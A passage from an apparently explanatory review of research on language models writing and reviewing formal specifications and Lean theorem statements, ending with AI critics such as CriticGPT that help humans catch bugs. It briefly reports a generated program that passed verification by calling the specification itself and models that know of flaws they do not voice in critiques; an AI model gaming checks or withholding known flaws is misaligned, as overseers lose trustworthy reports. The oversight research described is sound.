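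Even these passes can be trivial. For example, a model of a traffic junction in which the lights never change satisfies the property that crossing directions are never green together. The team therefore also did a stricter count, which included only passes where the system did something and the checked property demonstrably mattered. Across all the language models, the pass rate on the same outputs fell from 10.0% to 1.7%.

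Low scores can also understate what models can do. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to specify 164 short programming tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant. Scores ranged from 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But a specification passed only if Gemini found a formal proof that it allowed every correct example. Only 30% of the researchers' own carefully reviewed specifications passed that stage, so Gemini's 28% is close to the highest score the test could have shown.

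In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models C functions with a description of the intended behaviour and asked for everything the verifier VeriFast needs to check them. The models preserved the intended behaviour in over 91% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. Most of the errors came from unfamiliarity with VeriFast's rules about memory.

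Models also disagree when they formalise the same text twice. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny specification, and another write a program from its own reading of the same criteria. When GPT-4.1 mini did both jobs, the program met the specification in 59% of trials. With the strongest pair of models, the program met it in 34% of trials, and the two readings contradicted each other in 43%. Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which told one model to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer the clinical intent.

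Agreement was not always meaningful either. In one case the program passed because it called the specification instead of working out the criteria itself. In a preliminary version, both models received the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt because the shared list left no room for the models' outputs to differ.

### Specifications written from faulty code

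Developers often want a specification for a program that already exists and may contain a fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models an English requirement and a faulty C program without revealing the fault. Verification against a faithful specification should fail, because the program does not meet the requirement. For each model, the researchers' tests classed the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

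The worst outcome is a specification that the faulty program satisfies, which happened in 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 74 of those cases the specification was too weak to expose the fault, and in the other 111, about 4% of all attempts, it described what the faulty program did instead of what the requirement asked for. Far more often, models wrote invalid syntax, or a specification that was wrong in some other way or too complex to classify. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made all of these results worse.

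A specification that copies the code can be easier to verify than one that follows the requirement. One task is to count the cells in a growing diamond that is defined step by step. When GPT-5.5 saw both the requirement and the code, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the correct program met this specification. When it saw only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and verification succeeded immediately. Across 500 correct programs and three models, specifications written from code alone passed verification 23% of the time, compared with 18% when the models also saw the requirement.

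Wang and colleagues also compare producing specifications with reviewing programs. If a team used GPT-5.5's specifications to decide which programs to accept, it would accept only 25% of the correct programs and reject over 96% of the faulty ones. On a subset of 557 programs, they instead had GPT-5.5 work through each program in English, describing what was true after each step, and then judge whether the program met the requirement. GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and rejected 93.6% of the faulty ones.

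GPT-5.5 could therefore often tell that a program broke its requirement even when it could not state that requirement formally. The comparison is uneven, though, because the formal task also required annotations for every loop and a proof that the verifier could complete within 30 seconds.

### From reading formal text to reviewing it

Codex, an OpenAI model for code, gave an early sign that models read formal text better than they write it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, used it to translate mathematics between English and Isabelle, another proof assistant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, report that Codex had a 25.3% success rate when formalising school competition problems. It was far more reliable at translating Isabelle into English.

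One of Codex's mistakes suggests why. Asked to formalise a problem about a linear function, it wrote `linear f`, as though Isabelle already had a concept with that name. It got the statement right after seeing a related problem that spelled out what a line is. A reader doesn't have to come up with the exact terms the formal language accepts, because they are already on the page. Translating into English also requires less precision, since a slightly clumsy translation can still convey the meaning.

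Wu and colleagues proposed back-translation, which turns formal statements into plain English, as a way to create training data. Other researchers later used it for checking. Clover, a 2024 system for Dafny, had a model describe a contract in English without seeing the original description, then asked GPT-4 whether the two descriptions matched. In a single attempt, Clover accepted all 60 correct contracts and rejected 40% to 70% of each kind of incorrect contract. Its developers did not compare it with the simpler method of showing one model both texts and asking whether they agree. Amster and colleagues made that comparison for claimcheck in October 2026, on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and either a Dafny contract or a theorem statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq.

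### A defective contract that verifies

One Dafny requirement is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the resulting array `c`. The defective contract for it accepts any array that is not empty, and has one postcondition:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A Dafny slice includes the element at its first index but not the one at its last. For the array [5, 7, 9], this contract therefore specifies [5, 7], although the required result is [7, 9]. A method that drops the last element satisfies the contract, so the verifier accepts it. All 182 defective Dafny pairs in the collection pass verification in this way.

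Claimcheck reviews a contract in two steps. First, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the contract in English without seeing the requirement. Here it wrote that `c` contains all elements of `a` except the last one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that description with the requirement, without seeing the contract. It reported a mismatch because the requirement is to remove the first element, but in the description the last one is removed.

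### Why a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites

Researchers usually create faulty examples by damaging correct ones. If only the faulty contracts have been edited, a reviewer can score perfectly by rejecting whatever looks edited, without understanding any of it. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 pairs whose formal text they had rewritten without changing its meaning. The contracts for "Swap two integers" show the difference between the two kinds of edit. `X` and `Y` are the original values, and `x` and `y` are the values afterwards.

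| Change | Contract | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | `ensures x==Y`, `ensures y==X` | Yes |
| Harmless rewrite | `ensures (x==Y) && (y==X)` | Yes |
| Contract narrowed | The original plus `requires X==0` and `ensures y==0` | No, it covers only swaps in which the first number is 0 |
| Contract altered | `ensures x==X`, `ensures y==Y` | No, it leaves both numbers as they were |
| Requirement altered to "Assign the second integer to the first integer" | Same as the original | No, the contract now describes a different task |

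Amster and colleagues had to show that each rewrite was harmless. For Dafny and Lean, they kept a rewrite only if the software proved it equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used rules that hold for any statement, such as adding "and true".

The rewrites make guessing less effective but don't rule it out. A reviewer that recognised and rejected every edited formal text would have a macro recall of 100 on the theorem statements without the rewrites, and would still get 71 to 73 with them, because it would catch every damaged statement and accept the untouched ones. On Dafny it would get only 50, partly because some of the faulty pairs have an altered requirement and an untouched contract. A score in the 70s on the theorem statements is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

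### One reading or two

The simplest reviewer in the study is a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is given the requirement and the formal text and answers yes or no. The researchers also tested this call with the guidance given to claimcheck's judge, which lists rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged and kinds of mismatch to look for. The table shows macro recall.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
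|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Two steps, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Two steps, judge sees only the two English texts | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Guidance alone improves on the plain single call by 3 to 5 points, and the two-step method adds another 4 to 6. The guidance does not seem to reveal the answers, because leaving some of the benchmark's own rewrites off the list changed the two-step scores by less than a point.

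Having the judge fill in a detailed form instead of answering yes or no does not explain the gain either. When the researchers kept the form but removed the back-translation, so that the judge compared the requirement directly with the formal text, scores fell to between 77.5 and 86.7, and on every language they were below those of the single call with guidance.

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the two-step method raised the acceptance rate from about 71% to 87% compared with the guided single call, but lowered the catch rate from 96% to 88%. If half of a model's Lean statements were faithful, about 95% of those accepted by the single call would be faithful, compared with 88% for the two-step method. The single call is therefore better for someone who must not build on a wrong statement, even though its macro recall is lower.

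The two-step method may not be much better at telling faithful Lean statements from unfaithful ones, since d′, which measures discernment separately from strictness, is about 2.3 for both methods. On Dafny, however, the acceptance rate rose from about 86% to 92%, the catch rate from 92% to 94.5%, and d′ from 2.5 to 3.0.

### How the requirement biases the reading

Amster and colleagues expected back-translation to help because people who have read a requirement expect the formal text to match it. Someone who has just read "removes the front element" expects the contract to drop the first item, and may mistake `a[0..a.Length - 1]` for the correct `a[1..]` because the two slices look alike and have the same length. A reader who has not seen the requirement has to work out which items the slice contains.

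One experiment supports this directly. When the researchers showed the requirement to the model that writes the description, the judge's catch rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while its acceptance rate stayed the same or rose. The model's descriptions apparently became closer to the requirement than the contract itself was, which hid the mismatch from the judge.

However, this bias does not explain most of claimcheck's advantage. A reviewer made too agreeable by the requirement would miss many defects, but on Lean the guided single call caught 96% of them, and its errors were mostly rejections of faithful statements. Back-translation probably helps there by removing distractions. The describing model is told to ignore structure that carries no meaning, so the judge sees a doubly negated statement as a plain sentence. This would also explain why the judge did worse when it also saw the formal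 text, with an acceptance rate 10 to 12 points lower on the three theorem languages.

### Stronger judges gain less

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other judges, using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text. These are the macro recall scores on Lean:

| Judge | Single call | Single call with guidance | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
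| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |

DeepSeek's single-call verdicts were barely better than guessing, and back-translation raised its score by more than 27 points. Gemini gained nothing over a guided single call. The pattern is the same in the other languages, where Gemini's two-step score is always within a point of its guided single-call score.

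So back-translation seems to make up for a judge's difficulty in reading formal text, and a judge that reads it well gains little from the extra step. Choosing a better judge also mattered more than adding back-translation. On Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, one plain call to Gemini beat the full two-step method with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers did not test Gemini with the stronger version of claimcheck, in which the judge sees only English, so they may have underestimated how much back-translation could help it.

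Scores in the mid-90s may also reflect an easy benchmark more than a capable judge. In 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle pairs and 83% of the Rocq ones, the formal statement is the exact opposite of the correct one. This is the easiest defect in the collection to notice, and a competent author would rarely commit it. The Lean and Dafny defects are more varied and include shifted constants and missing conditions. Every text is a single contract or theorem statement, short enough to take in at once. Amster and colleagues did not ask the judges to write any of these specifications, so their results cannot show whether a model reviews specifications better than it writes them.

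### Errors that nobody planted

Mistakes in real specifications are common. A hand check of a benchmark for verified programming, cited by Amster and colleagues, found that about a tenth of its specifications were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the original task. Published collections of Lean theorem statements also contain defects.

Back-translation's advantage on such errors is uncertain. In an earlier comparison, which Amster and colleagues also cite, the Mathesis project used DeepSeek-V3 to review Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Direct judging scored 0.85 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, while back-translation scored 0.65. The collection had no harmless rewrites, which are among the cases where claimcheck helps. An English description may also omit the detail that a capable author got wrong.

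Agarwal and colleagues come closest to comparing reviewing with producing on natural errors. They had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 527 specifications it had written, and compared its verdicts with the results of executing the specifications. The model had succeeded on 58% of the 581 writing tasks. When reviewing, it accepted 310 of the 336 specifications that passed the tests (92%) and rejected 142 of the 191 that failed (74%). Of the specifications it accepted, 86% had passed, compared with 64% of all those it reviewed, but it also accepted 49 that had failed.

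These figures also allow a partial comparison of writing and reviewing on the same tasks. Every faulty specification came from a task the model had just failed, and it recognised about three-quarters of them as faulty. It also accepted nearly all of its correct specifications, so it was not simply rejecting everything. However, it saw no correct specifications for the tasks it had failed, so its acceptance rate on those is unknown. It also made only one attempt at each task, and might have solved some of the failed ones on another try.

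The tests are not a perfect standard either. When the researchers used more tests, more specifications failed, so a specification that passes them all may still contain a mistake. Some of the reviewer's 26 apparent false alarms may therefore have been justified. The 49 misses are more certain, because each of those specifications gets a concrete case wrong. The researchers could run the specifications against tests only because contest problems come with thousands of examples of right and wrong behaviour. A new requirement usually has no such examples, so the model's review, at 74%, may be the only check available.

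### Screeners and final judges

Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, tested reviewers on a simpler kind of formal text. Their specifications describe business questions, such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half, and record which data to use, what to change and which limits to respect. Models wrote a correct specification 52% of the time. In one typical failure, the specification left out the question's restriction to one type of email, so the chart covered all emails but looked normal.

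Models flagged 64% of the specifications as containing an error, while human annotators flagged 44%. The models' agreement with the annotators was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.218, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models were worse at naming the kind of error, and reported some kinds up to 23 times as often as people did. Gathani and colleagues conclude that models can screen specifications for human review but should not make the final decision.

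The models may not be reliable enough even to screen specifications for human review. The flag rates and the kappa imply that they caught roughly 77% of the faulty specifications and accepted a little under half of the sound ones. (The paper also reports that 64% of the verdicts were correct, but its other figures imply about 60%.) If people read only the flagged specifications, they would still have to read almost two-thirds of the total and would never see nearly a quarter of the faulty ones.

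When people identified the type of error in a specification and a model repaired it, the share of correct specifications rose from 52% to 80%. But some repairs damaged neighbouring parts of the specification, so a repaired specification needs another review.

### TLA+ and Alloy

No published study appears to have tested language models as reviewers of specifications in TLA+ or Alloy, a compact language for describing the structure of software. In most existing work, models write the specifications. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, had older open models translate 400 Python programs into TLA+. Within three tries, the best model produced TLA+ that the checker could run for 66% of the programs. In *LM2Alloy* (2026), GPT-4o writes Alloy specifications from a software library's documentation and source code, and the system turns them into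 tests for the library.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) comes closest to a review. In it, models write test cases for checking Alloy specifications. The model only has to produce an example that the requirement allows or forbids, not judge the specification itself. The Alloy software can then determine whether the specification allows that example.

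Results from Dafny contracts may not carry over to these languages, particularly TLA+. A TLA+ specification describes how a whole system moves from one state to the next, and an error may lie in how several individually sensible steps combine or in something the specification omits. For example, if every request must eventually receive an answer, the specification needs a fairness condition, which obliges the system to take a step that stays available. Without one, the specification allows the system to stop forever. A reviewer could compare an accurate English translation of each line with the requirement and still miss the problem.

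Alloy already has suitable material for a test. Cunha and Macedo drew on Alloy4Fun, a website where students write small specifications from English requirements and software compares each attempt with a hidden correct answer. Its stored submissions include many faulty specifications that people wrote in good faith, each with a requirement and a reliable label.

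## Lean theorem statements: finding real translation errors

Several research groups have tested model reviewers on collections of Lean theorem statements that people or models mistranslated by accident, a kind of test that Alloy still lacks. Most of those reviewers did worse than claimcheck, whose two-step method caught 88% of unfaithful Lean statements and accepted 87% of faithful ones in a test with planted errors.

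### Mistakes that the kernel cannot notice

An exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space W. The task is to prove that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T, and that T maps onto its whole range. ProofNet, a collection of 371 textbook theorems, includes a Lean version. In current syntax it is roughly this:

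```
theorem exercise_3_8 {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V] [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W]
    (T : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V,
      U ⊓ LinearMap.ker T = ⊥ ∧ U.map T = LinearMap.range T
```

The condition `[FiniteDimensional F V]` is missing, so the theorem also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. The kernel doesn't check the Lean statement against the English exercise, so it will correctly certify a proof of the more general theorem.

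Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result fails without the missing condition, but it holds in every dimension, because the axiom of choice guarantees that the null space has a complement, which can serve as U. The translation differs from the exercise but is still true, and a reviewer could reasonably accept it.

Other errors in their audit are less debatable. One problem is to find the t between 1 and 6 for which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, and the answer is t = 2. The Lean version makes t a natural number, and subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives zero when the result would be negative. At t = 2, the 4 − 24 becomes 0 and the whole expression becomes 180, so the theorem is false and can't be proved.

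An early Lean version of a CombiBench olympiad problem had the opposite fault, because its hypotheses contradicted each other. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N, and the Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word in the Lean version. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model can prove the Lean statement in a few lines without doing any of the intended mathematics.

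Some of these hazards follow patterns that a program can search for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such programs over 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Many of the versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates. But a program that looks for unguarded subtraction cannot check whether a theorem means the same thing as its English source.

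### Ninety-two problems, six questions each

For errors of meaning, the researchers turned to language models. They assembled 92 problems with known labels, taken from community reports and from comparisons between original and corrected benchmarks. Each prompt described one type of error, gave three worked examples, and asked whether a Lean statement had an error of that type. Six types and 92 problems made 552 judgements. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on:

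| Reviewer | Errors found | Reports that were right | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 24% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 30% | 68.1% |

These rates imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 15% of the questions, or roughly one per problem. A reviewer that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time while finding nothing. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" about 3.5 times per problem. Its acceptance rate, the share of questions whose correct answer was "no" that it got right, was about 48%, and Sonnet's was about 65%.

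The models' scores varied a lot by type of error. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The examples come from the researchers' prompts and definitions.

| Type of error | Example | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | A definite integral stands in for an indefinite one | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Wrong or missing condition | "Some prime p" becomes "some number p" | 0.51 | 0.48 |
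| Wrong range or quantifier | A sum runs from 0 to n − 1 instead of 1 to n | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong number system | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Faulty original problem | No numbers satisfy the problem's own conditions | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Mistranslated logic | The hypotheses contradict each other | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain the pattern by how visible the discrepancy is. When "prime" has no counterpart in the Lean text, a reviewer can find the omission by checking the conditions one at a time. That check may not catch mistranslated logic. In the example of contradictory hypotheses, the problem lists increasing numbers a₁ to aₙ and then sets the next number equal to a₁ so that a formula can wrap around. The Lean version includes that extra number in the increasing list, so it has to be both larger than a₁ and equal to it. Every phrase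 of the problem has a counterpart in the Lean text, and the reviewer can find the error only by working out what two of the hypotheses imply together.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because F1 also falls when a type of error is rare. A reviewer that finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags half of the correct cases has an F1 of 0.59 if 30% of cases are errors, but 0.24 if 8% are. Much of the gap could therefore come from some types of error being rarer than others.

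### Why so many of the reports were wrong

Real errors were rare, which also accounts for much of the low precision. If half of the 552 questions had concerned real errors, about 64% of GPT-5.2's reports and 71% of Sonnet's would have been right, given the same detection and false-alarm rates. Claimcheck's two-step method would be right in about 87% of its rejections if half of the statements were unfaithful, but in only about 55% if 15% were.

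The rest of the shortfall comes from the lower acceptance rates, and the test's design probably lowered them. A reviewer had to assign each error to the right type, so a report that described a real flaw but gave the wrong type counted as a false alarm. The types are hard to tell apart. If a problem concerns positive integers and the Lean version allows zero, Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a wrong domain in one part of their paper and a missing condition in another. So more than 24% of GPT-5.2's reports may have identified real errors.

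Natural errors are also subtler than most planted ones, because they come from attempts to get the statement right. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example from a set of 227 university-level statements. The original states that a non-empty set of real square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version is false, although it looks like a word-for-word translation. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the translation's faithfulness 10 out of 10, and GPT-5.2 rated it 6. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

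Labels for real translation errors are less certain than labels for planted ones. When someone deletes a condition on purpose, the right verdict is known. On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Some of a model's apparent false alarms may be disagreements of this kind.

### The same reviewer with better authors

Rarity matters more as the authors of Lean statements improve. If e is the share of statements that are unfaithful, then

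$$\text{share of rejections that are right} = \frac{e \times \text{catch rate}}{e \times \text{catch rate} + (1-e)(1-\text{acceptance rate})}$$

With both rates at 90%, this share is 79% when 30% of statements are unfaithful and 8% when 1% are.

Zhang and colleagues observed a drop of this size. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, accepting a translation only if it compiled and both models graded it at least 9 out of 10. The judges rejected 67 compiling statements by a GPT-5.2 agent that had search tools and feedback from Lean. A majority of the human reviewers agreed with 54 of those rejections (81%). GPT-5.2 then judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 compiling statements, but only 4 of those rejections (7%) appeared to be right.

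Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a person, reviewed those 54 with access to Lean, so it was partly reviewing its own work. GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. On rejections that people had already labelled, this procedure missed about one real error in six, too few to change the overall conclusion. Some of the evidence does not depend on any model's opinion. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one translation and rejected another that Lean proved equivalent.

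An older model can therefore become a poor critic of newer ones even if its own rates stay the same. A growing share of its objections will be to correct statements written in unfamiliar ways, and someone who revises the statement after each objection will waste time and may introduce errors.

### Errors in statements written by experts

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people make these mistakes. Six senior doctoral students with experience of formalisation examined 859 statements from the widely used benchmarks miniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet. Two of them compared each Lean statement with its English problem, and a third settled disagreements. They found semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. One ProofNet statement had 11 in place of √11 and "degree less than 80" in place of "degree at most 80".

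They applied a strict standard and also counted a statement as wrong if it included the answer that the original problem asked the reader to find. Some users would consider this harmless, since a Lean theorem has to state some answer.

The labelled statements form a benchmark for reviewers called ConsistencyCheck. The most accurate of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right verdict 85.8% of the time, so it erred on about one statement in seven. By the error rates above, approving every statement would have been right 74% of the time. (The precision and recall that the paper gives for most of the judges imply a lower figure, about 62%.)

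Gemini ranked first and accepted 97% of the faithful statements, but it caught only between half and 70% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which of those two figures is right. GPT-5 was less accurate overall, at 82.5%, and accepted 83% of the faithful statements. But it caught more of the unfaithful ones under either figure, so someone cleaning up a benchmark would probably prefer it.

### Is a faithful statement easier to recognise than to write?

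Chen and colleagues call judging a statement "inherently simpler than generation", and argue that if models err 14% of the time at judging, their struggles with generation are unsurprising. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) make a similar assumption in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* to justify using a model as a judge.

The averages seem to support this. On ProofNet, GPT-5 wrote a faithful statement for 44.6% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8.1%, far below their accuracy as judges. But most of GPT-5's failures were failures to compile rather than errors in meaning. Only 49.5% of its statements compiled, and a model judge rated about 90% of those faithful. GPT-5 mostly lacked command of the formal language, as Codex did with Isabelle, and a reviewer needs less of that than a writer does.

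Zhang and colleagues' experiments better separate errors in syntax from errors in meaning. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements out of 227, and the judges accepted 45. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Syntax was the first obstacle, but after Lean's feedback had removed most syntax errors, the judges still rejected more than a third of the compiling statements for their meaning.

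The evidence that the two judges can review translations reliably is weaker than it looks. In a random sample of translations by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, 53 compiled. The judges agreed with the human majority on 48 of these, but approving all 53 would have matched the majority on 47.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 graded 47 of its own single-attempt translations as faithful, and 189 of GPT-6 Astra's. At least 142 of those 189 must therefore be translations of statements that GPT-5.2 had failed to translate itself. If nearly all of them are faithful, as Astra's low rate of detected errors suggests, then GPT-5.2 can recognise good translations that it could not write in one attempt. Astra made too few known errors to show whether GPT-5.2 can also catch bad translations of the same statements.

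Reading and writing can also fail together. Gui and colleagues changed single numbers or symbols in written proofs and asked seven models to translate the proofs into Lean. For example, an altered proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. The models often restored the original content instead of translating the altered text. A reviewer that checks a proof by first translating it into Lean could therefore correct an error while translating and then certify the corrected version.

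### When a theorem turns out to be too easy

A prover can expose a bad statement by proving it suspiciously fast, without any check of what the statement means. The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124, which concerns whether sums of distinct powers of certain numbers reach every sufficiently large whole number. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the Lean version, and within hours it found and formalised a proof of a problem listed as open for almost thirty years.

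The proof was very short. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether sums of distinct terms of a sequence reach every whole number. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a misformalisation, but the Lean translation was probably accurate. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote that the Lean statement correctly expressed a problem Erdős had posed in two collections in 1997. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors contains a harder version, which the proof does not appear to settle. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder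 version and miswritten it. A reviewer comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 wording should have accepted the translation, and only someone who also knew the 1996 paper could have spotted the discrepancy.

An easy proof is therefore a reason to recheck every step from the intention to the formal text, but it does not show which step went wrong. The problem may also just be easy. Bloom pointed out that few people had seriously tried this one.

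This route works for statements that are too weak or that contain a contradiction. It is much less useful for statements that are too strong or false. Unless the prover finds a disproof, failing to prove a false statement looks the same as failing to prove a hard one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems whose Lean versions were demonstrably faulty, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The route also does not expose a wrong statement that is about as hard to prove as the right one.

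Provers can also compare a new translation with a trusted one by trying to prove that each implies the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) explains why this test gets less reliable as provers improve. "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because its library proves both, so a prover can derive either from the other without using the premise. Under two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings.

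Their remedy is to inspect each proof and allow only steps that rephrase, specialise or weaken the other statement. This check accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and it accepted 81% of 407 equivalent pairs with the best prompt. But it needs a trusted Lean version to start from, and it would reproduce any mistake in that version.

### Judging phrase by phrase

In the newest work, reviewers must show which words of the original correspond to which parts of the Lean text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 translations with surrounding material from the source textbooks. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases to code and marking each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. A required condition with no counterpart counts as an unfaithful link to nothing.

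GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, had a macro recall of 93.1 on the usual measure, which is a verdict on each whole translation. The researchers derived these verdicts from the links in each translation. However, the model identified every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When a translation had exactly two defects, it usually found one of them, so an author who corrected the reported defect would still have a wrong theorem.

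The scoring is somewhat harsh, because a model that drew one broad link over several separate discrepancies could get credit for only one. But the models had never linked most of the defects they missed, and trying again helped little. On average, a model missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three of its attempts.

Defects that depend on an earlier page were especially easy to miss. Another of Axler's exercises doesn't specify whether its vector space is real or complex, because the book says earlier that its results cover both. ProofNet's Lean version covers only the complex case. GPT-6 Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved such context, even though the relevant passages were in its prompt. The earlier finding that reviewers are better at spotting missing conditions may hold only when the condition appears in the problem itself.

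Feng and colleagues also removed the context from 146 translations. This left 85 with no determinate verdict, because the statement had one reasonable reading that made the Lean version faithful and another that made it unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. It usually answered according to one reading and returned a definite verdict. But when the researchers supplied context for each reading in turn, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time.

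## Programs: judging code against its requirement without running it

Running a program tests it only on the inputs that someone thinks to try, so it can miss a bug like the one in `largest`, which appears only on lists of negative numbers. Reviewers therefore also read code and judge whether it would meet its requirement on every input. Research on language models as code reviewers grew out of the more general question of whether a model that recognises a bad answer can also explain what is wrong with it.

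### Producing, recognising and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write answers, to judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write critiques that name the flaw. To put these abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each one led to:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
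- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one that its own judgement rates higher.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious critique. A person or a checking program decides which critiques are valid.

For example, suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Choosing between two of its answers at random would leave its score at 50%. Perfect judgement would raise it to 75%, because both answers are wrong only a quarter of the time.

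Discrimination and critique both beat plain generation, except on tasks the models could not do at all. Which of the two did better depended on the task. 3-SAT is an NP problem in which the model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique only has to name one clause that fails, yet the models' judgements picked better answers than their critiques did. The same happened with summaries of short texts, and larger models did not close the gap. Critiques picked better answers on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions.

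Part of the critiques' advantage there may come from the scoring. A critique counted only if the checker confirmed it, so a model could guess at a flaw without penalty.

Saunders and colleagues interpret the opposite gap, on summaries, as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express as critiques. They also mention that a model may instead recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without finding any flaw. If the first explanation is right, a model may detect a flaw and still raise no objections in its review.

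The critiques still helped people. When the researchers had writers hide a flaw in a summary, human reviewers found it 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45% of the time with them.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

Another OpenAI team then applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes passages of a program and comments on them. Jan Leike, who argued that evaluation is easier than generation, co-authored both papers.

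Most of the programs used to train CriticGPT contained planted errors. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as though they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind that ranked highly. Knowing the bug made it much easier for contractors to agree on which critiques had caught it.

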